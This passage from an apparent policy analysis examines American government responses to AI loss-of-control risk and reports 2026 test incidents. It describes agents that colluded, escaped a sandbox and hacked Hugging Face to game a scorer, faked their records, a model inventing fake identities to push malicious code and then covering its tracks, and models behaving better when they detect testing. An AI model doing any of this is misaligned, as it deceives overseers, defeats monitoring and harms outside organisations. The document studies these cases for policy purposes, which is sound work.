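The deleted database would be a deviation. The scale lets officials take a small failure seriously without announcing a national emergency. However, Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain to place on the scale. The scale therefore doesn't cover gradual dependence on AI, one of the three routes to loss of control in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

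According to the Playbook, loss of control has two elements. The first is a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster. The second is a malfunction that triggers the disaster. The malfunction may be misalignment or an ordinary technical fault, so solving alignment would not remove the danger entirely.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic pressure to bring about the state of vulnerability, and think it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They give no probabilities, but an invented example shows how a small yearly risk adds up. If a vulnerable country had a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious enough malfunction, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of these malfunctions would reduce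 the chance of a disaster to about 5 per cent. This assumes the safeguards work equally well for all 50 years, which is optimistic if the AI keeps getting more capable.

The advice on preparedness covers three things that people can control without understanding a model's goals:

- where they use it, with extra care in the armed forces, critical infrastructure and AI research;
- which tools and connections they give it;
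- what they permit it to do with them.

The Playbook recommends granting an agent only the permissions its task requires. In the database case, the user had told the agent not to change anything but had left it able to do so. Removing that ability would have protected the data whether the agent was scheming or merely faulty. This is probably the most useful advice in any of these plans for the systems people have now. But an agent that must ask before every important step saves less time. Stix and colleagues want people to weigh that drawback openly, and to have emergency plans and constant monitoring in case they misjudge it.

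### Testing for loss of control at the Energy Department

In September 2025 Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced AI for loss of control. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme and give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

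The bill defines loss of control in seven ways. Some are serious, such as an AI system that subverts attempts to shut it down. But the definition also includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three. A definition this broad would be a poor trigger for an emergency, though it does little harm in a research programme, where testers can sort the trivial cases from the serious ones.

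The bill's main weakness is that developers must take part in the tests but do not have to pass them. If testers found that a model tried to escape, the department would give the company a report and recommend ways to contain the model, but the company could still release it. The senators intended the results to guide later legislation. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system. It would also prepare options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence.

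The Energy Department has relevant experience from its nuclear weapons laboratories. But it also runs the Genesis Mission, so it would have a conflict of interest like the one the Drell panel found in reviews of weapons safety.

The bill has made little progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who chairs a subcommittee of the committee considering it, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry might still stop it. In June, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed the bill's referral to the committee in September 2025 as the latest action, and there is no sign that it has moved since. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order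 and industry accord*, 2026), which does not help the bill's chances. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The law requires the Pentagon to think about AGI but contains little about losing control of it. Senator Mike Rounds, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre's testimony, introduced a bill four months later to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee at the Pentagon. The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes a version of this committee, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

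AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's duties. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, so its conclusions could be influential. It must forecast how AI will develop, plan how the Pentagon will adopt and govern systems approaching AGI, and study what America's adversaries might do with them. Two of its six duties concern adversaries, but none mentions misalignment or an AI system acting on its own against people's wishes. The closest requirement is to assess whether people can override AI through technical, policy or other controls.

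An override is valuable, and the committee could use this duty to ask whether a misaligned system would obey one. But it could also satisfy the law by considering only commanders' authority. Of Mitre's five problems, the law deals most clearly with those that involve rival armed forces. The rest of the act has a similar emphasis. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who study AI law, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed up its adoption. Another provision, described in Lawfare, directs the National Security Agency to prepare guidance on protecting AI from foreign theft and sabotage.

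The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every three months. It does not appear to have announced that the committee has met. A public report is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee's legal authority ends in December 2027. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that another Pentagon office, which oversees the military's responsible use of AI, had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

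### Would the signs come in time?

Steven Kelly, another of the framework's designers, worked for the FBI and the National Security Council. In the institute's interview, he says that loss of control threatens national security "regardless of which nation develops it", and that the issue is not one country's advantage over another. This is unusually clear evidence that a security professional can take the danger seriously without treating it as a threat from a foreign enemy. The methods also help, because they encourage people to agree on the danger signs before a company has money at stake in a particular model.

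But warning works only if analysts recognise the signs. In 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian troops gather near the Suez Canal and decided that they were probably on exercise. Egypt attacked shortly afterwards. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who also worked on the framework, says that people often dismiss worrying AI behaviour as "glitches". A capable system could make the signs even harder to recognise by hiding the behaviour. In tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware that they were being evaluated, so a drop in recorded incidents might mean either that models had become better aligned or that they had become better at recognising tests. The institute therefore wants continuous monitoring of AI systems in use, but that also works only if the systems do not conceal what they do.

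Gradual dependence on AI might trigger none of the seven indicators, because they all describe misbehaviour by an AI system, and software that works as instructed could pass every check. To detect dependence, an analyst would have to study the organizations that rely on the software instead.

A response might also fail even if the warning came in time. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written very little about what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control, and proposes preparing to contain and neutralise it while making infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Such work could be extremely valuable because, as *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* observes, a society able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would be safe from both misaligned systems and human misuse. But there is reason to doubt that defenders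 could achieve this, since they would have to protect every important system against an attacker better than they are at finding weaknesses.

A government preoccupied with competition may still prepare for AI incidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive AI strategy, because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem. This argument does not require slowing down, so an official who wants to beat China can accept it, but it is also unlikely to persuade that official to hold back a dangerous model.

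None of this does much to align AI systems. Somani and colleagues recommend prioritizing safety and alignment measures, but Stix and colleagues focus on a system's surroundings because researchers still understand too little about how its abilities and inclinations lead to loss of control. That is a sensible choice for an emergency plan, but it means that when a company's best model triggers a warning and nobody knows how to correct the model, the safest response is to stop using it. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the Pentagon's committee would give anyone the power to order a company to stop using a model.

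## The American government's response to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The attacks happened during two tests of the agents' hacking skills, one at OpenAI and the other at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). By early December, President Trump had put the head of American intelligence in charge of an AI task force, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and the National Security Agency had reportedly asked two companies to pause part of their research. There is very little public evidence that the July incidents led to these steps.

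### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had to exploit a specific flaw in a program to capture a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a software service inside OpenAI's network. They found login credentials exposed online and used them against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its systems, saw some internal data and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

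OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

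Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had unintentionally set tasks that no agent could do. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

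Training had made this worse. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for submitting the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often during one of the research model's training runs.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected an automatic scorer to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. On this account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. But the scorer did not check how they had got their flags, so they could have received full marks just by submitting them.

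In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined anyway because it might help the others cheat, and because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI may have encouraged this habit by training its models to collaborate. Some agents also faked entries in their own records, apparently to fool the scorer rather than the staff.

OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigation would cover and left out the earlier training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's systems. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They could not rule out that a model that had taken part in the attack would mislead them about it. The two reports agree on the impossible tasks and the message board, so those findings are the best supported.

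The weeks before the attack matter as much for security policy as the attack itself. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team noticed this at around the time. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alarm in early July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

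### Mythos 5 and the fake identities

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller incident at the British institute, during 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which seven models had to break into a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

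In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI ended every run within an hour of its security staff noticing unusual traffic on 28 July.

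AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters, as it usually did in such tests. It had also misconfigured some instructions, so an agent could wrongly conclude that it had to go beyond the task to succeed. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions did the same kind of thing in other runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation to examine whether the model had acted innocently, thinking it was all a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person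 did not lower the rate of attacks. The model's stated belief that nobody was real therefore looks more like an excuse than a mistake, though it is hard to be sure what such statements mean in a language model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The British researchers found similar problems in other companies' models. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

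### What people called the incidents

Journalists mostly used the language of computer crime. Axios called the OpenAI incident a "breach", and the headline of its *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes the British incident as hacking. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) calls it an attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) uses the phrase "rogue AI incident", which is closer to the idea of lost control.

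The investigators were less consistent. AISI declared a "security incident" in July and stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, since they were allowed to use the internet. But it also distinguished the case from deliberate misuse, and by October it was writing about failures of alignment. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

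Neither incident was a loss of control on a strict definition, because people could still stop the agents and did. Both would probably count as deviations, the mildest of the three degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. But for nearly two weeks, OpenAI's power to stop its agents was not much use, because nobody with the authority to stop them understood what the agents were doing.

The choice of words also affects what a government does next. OpenAI's report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. In the first, OpenAI warns that criminals and other attackers will use groups of agents like these, and recommends stronger defences. The second covers how OpenAI's own training had rewarded cheating. A government that treated the incident only as a break-in could follow all the advice on defence without ever asking how OpenAI trains its models.

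### Washington from August to December

American politicians heard about the incidents. The Record wrote in early August that the companies' disclosures had "rattled policymakers". According to Forkast, a trade publication, Representative Ted Lieu said the British findings made the proposed AI Kill Switch Act more urgent.

President Trump was less worried, and on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Someone can accept that AI agents break into companies and still doubt that they will destroy humanity, so his remark does not quite dismiss the incidents. But he made it less than three weeks after OpenAI published its technical report, so the report had not visibly changed his mind.

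The same month, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The players in RAND's exercises had wanted a way to talk to China about rogue AI before a crisis. One government could use such a channel to tell the other that an attack had come from a runaway agent and not from its armed forces. The channel would be just as useful after an attack by criminals, so its existence alone does not show which danger the two governments had in mind.

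On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is also meant to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators, among others, and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would, in effect, police itself.

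Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, though *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him as leading it jointly with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

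The group includes both an intelligence director, who mostly deals with foreign threats, and the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate American companies. None of the named members comes from the Commerce Department, which has a centre that tests AI models for the government. Fortune's account of the announcement mentions neither the July incidents nor AI that pursues goals of its own.

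The task force came closer to addressing loss of control when it began work. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The article's page title refers to reports of "rogue behaviour", which could include a misaligned agent, though the phrase may be the journalist's rather than the task force's. If the 120 days started in mid-October, they will end in mid-February 2027. The task force does not seem to have published any findings by early December.

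Trump's public position kept changing. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, the day he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if guardrails are voluntary. Under the first, how much caution Trump would accept depends on how far ahead of China he thinks the United States is.

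In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that keep payments, messages and state secrets private (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in their research. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it.

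On 5 December, the two companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

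### Did the incidents cause any of this?

Lieu's remark is the only clear case of an American official citing one of the incidents as a reason to act, and it concerned a bill in Congress rather than an action by the administration.

The task force's demand for reports is the best case for a causal link. The task force made the demand twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and asked for the kind of information the government would have lacked if OpenAI had kept quiet. The British and Anthropic studies of Mythos 5's alignment cannot have influenced the demand, because they appeared a week after it. The demand might also have followed from the industry's new accord or the September agreement with China, since a government needs to know about incidents before it can discuss them.

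Other explanations for the task force itself are at least as good. Company leaders had just called for a coordinated slowdown, and several parts of the government were working on AI without anyone clearly in charge. Trump said his purpose was to keep America in the lead. An administration with those concerns could have created the same task force even if the agents had not left their sandbox.

The incidents seem even less likely to explain the NSA's request, which was a response to weaknesses the companies reported. The July attacks don't clearly explain Trump's change of tone either, because he made the "hoax" remark after them and before he said "I don't mind guardrails". Private briefings may have persuaded him later, and if so, there may be no public record of it for years.

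### A warning taken up, or only the part that looked like a weapon

One reading is that the security institutions acted on the warning about losing control of AI. A senior intelligence official now has the job of coordinating American policy on AI, which none had a year earlier. Companies have instructions to report problems to the government, and the United States and China have agreed to discuss incidents. Few of the research groups that asked for such measures would have expected this administration to adopt them.

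The other reading is that these institutions addressed only what looked like a weapon or a rival. One way to compare the two readings is to ask which of the government's measures would have affected OpenAI's agents in July if the measures had been in place then.

| Measure | Would it have applied to OpenAI's agents? |
|---|---|
| Voluntary government review before release | Not to the main model, which OpenAI never meant to release |
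| Channel to China for AI incidents | Probably only if the agents had reached Chinese systems |
| Task force's demand for reports | Yes, if it covers what happens inside a company |
| NSA's request on cryptography | No, because it limits a field of research |

The NSA's request is the best evidence for the second reading, because a security agency did reportedly ask AI companies to slow down. The danger was that the models might help someone break codes, which even a perfectly aligned model would do if its owners asked. In September, when company leaders proposed a general slowdown for safety, Trump rejected it because of China.

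This contrast is not quite fair, because pausing one line of research gives up much less of the American lead than slowing everything. Weaknesses in widely used codes also endanger the public, and the NSA is responsible for protecting the government's secrets. But the pause it reportedly requested was also a way to keep useful knowledge from rivals, which intelligence agencies have always wanted. Nobody in the government is known to have asked OpenAI to pause anything because its training had rewarded cheating.

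The public evidence fits the second reading better, with the demand for reports as the main exception. But five months is a short time to judge the government's response. The Pentagon took seven years after Goldsboro to set numerical limits on nuclear accidents, and the task force still has more than two months left. An intelligence director may also do much of the work in secret.

How much of an exception it is will depend on what companies have to report. A rule that covered only successful break-ins at other organisations would not have required OpenAI to report anything until Hugging Face had already been harmed. If the rule also covered agents reaching the internet without permission, it would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in. Officials would still have had to recognise a few agents leaving notes about a missing file as a national security matter.
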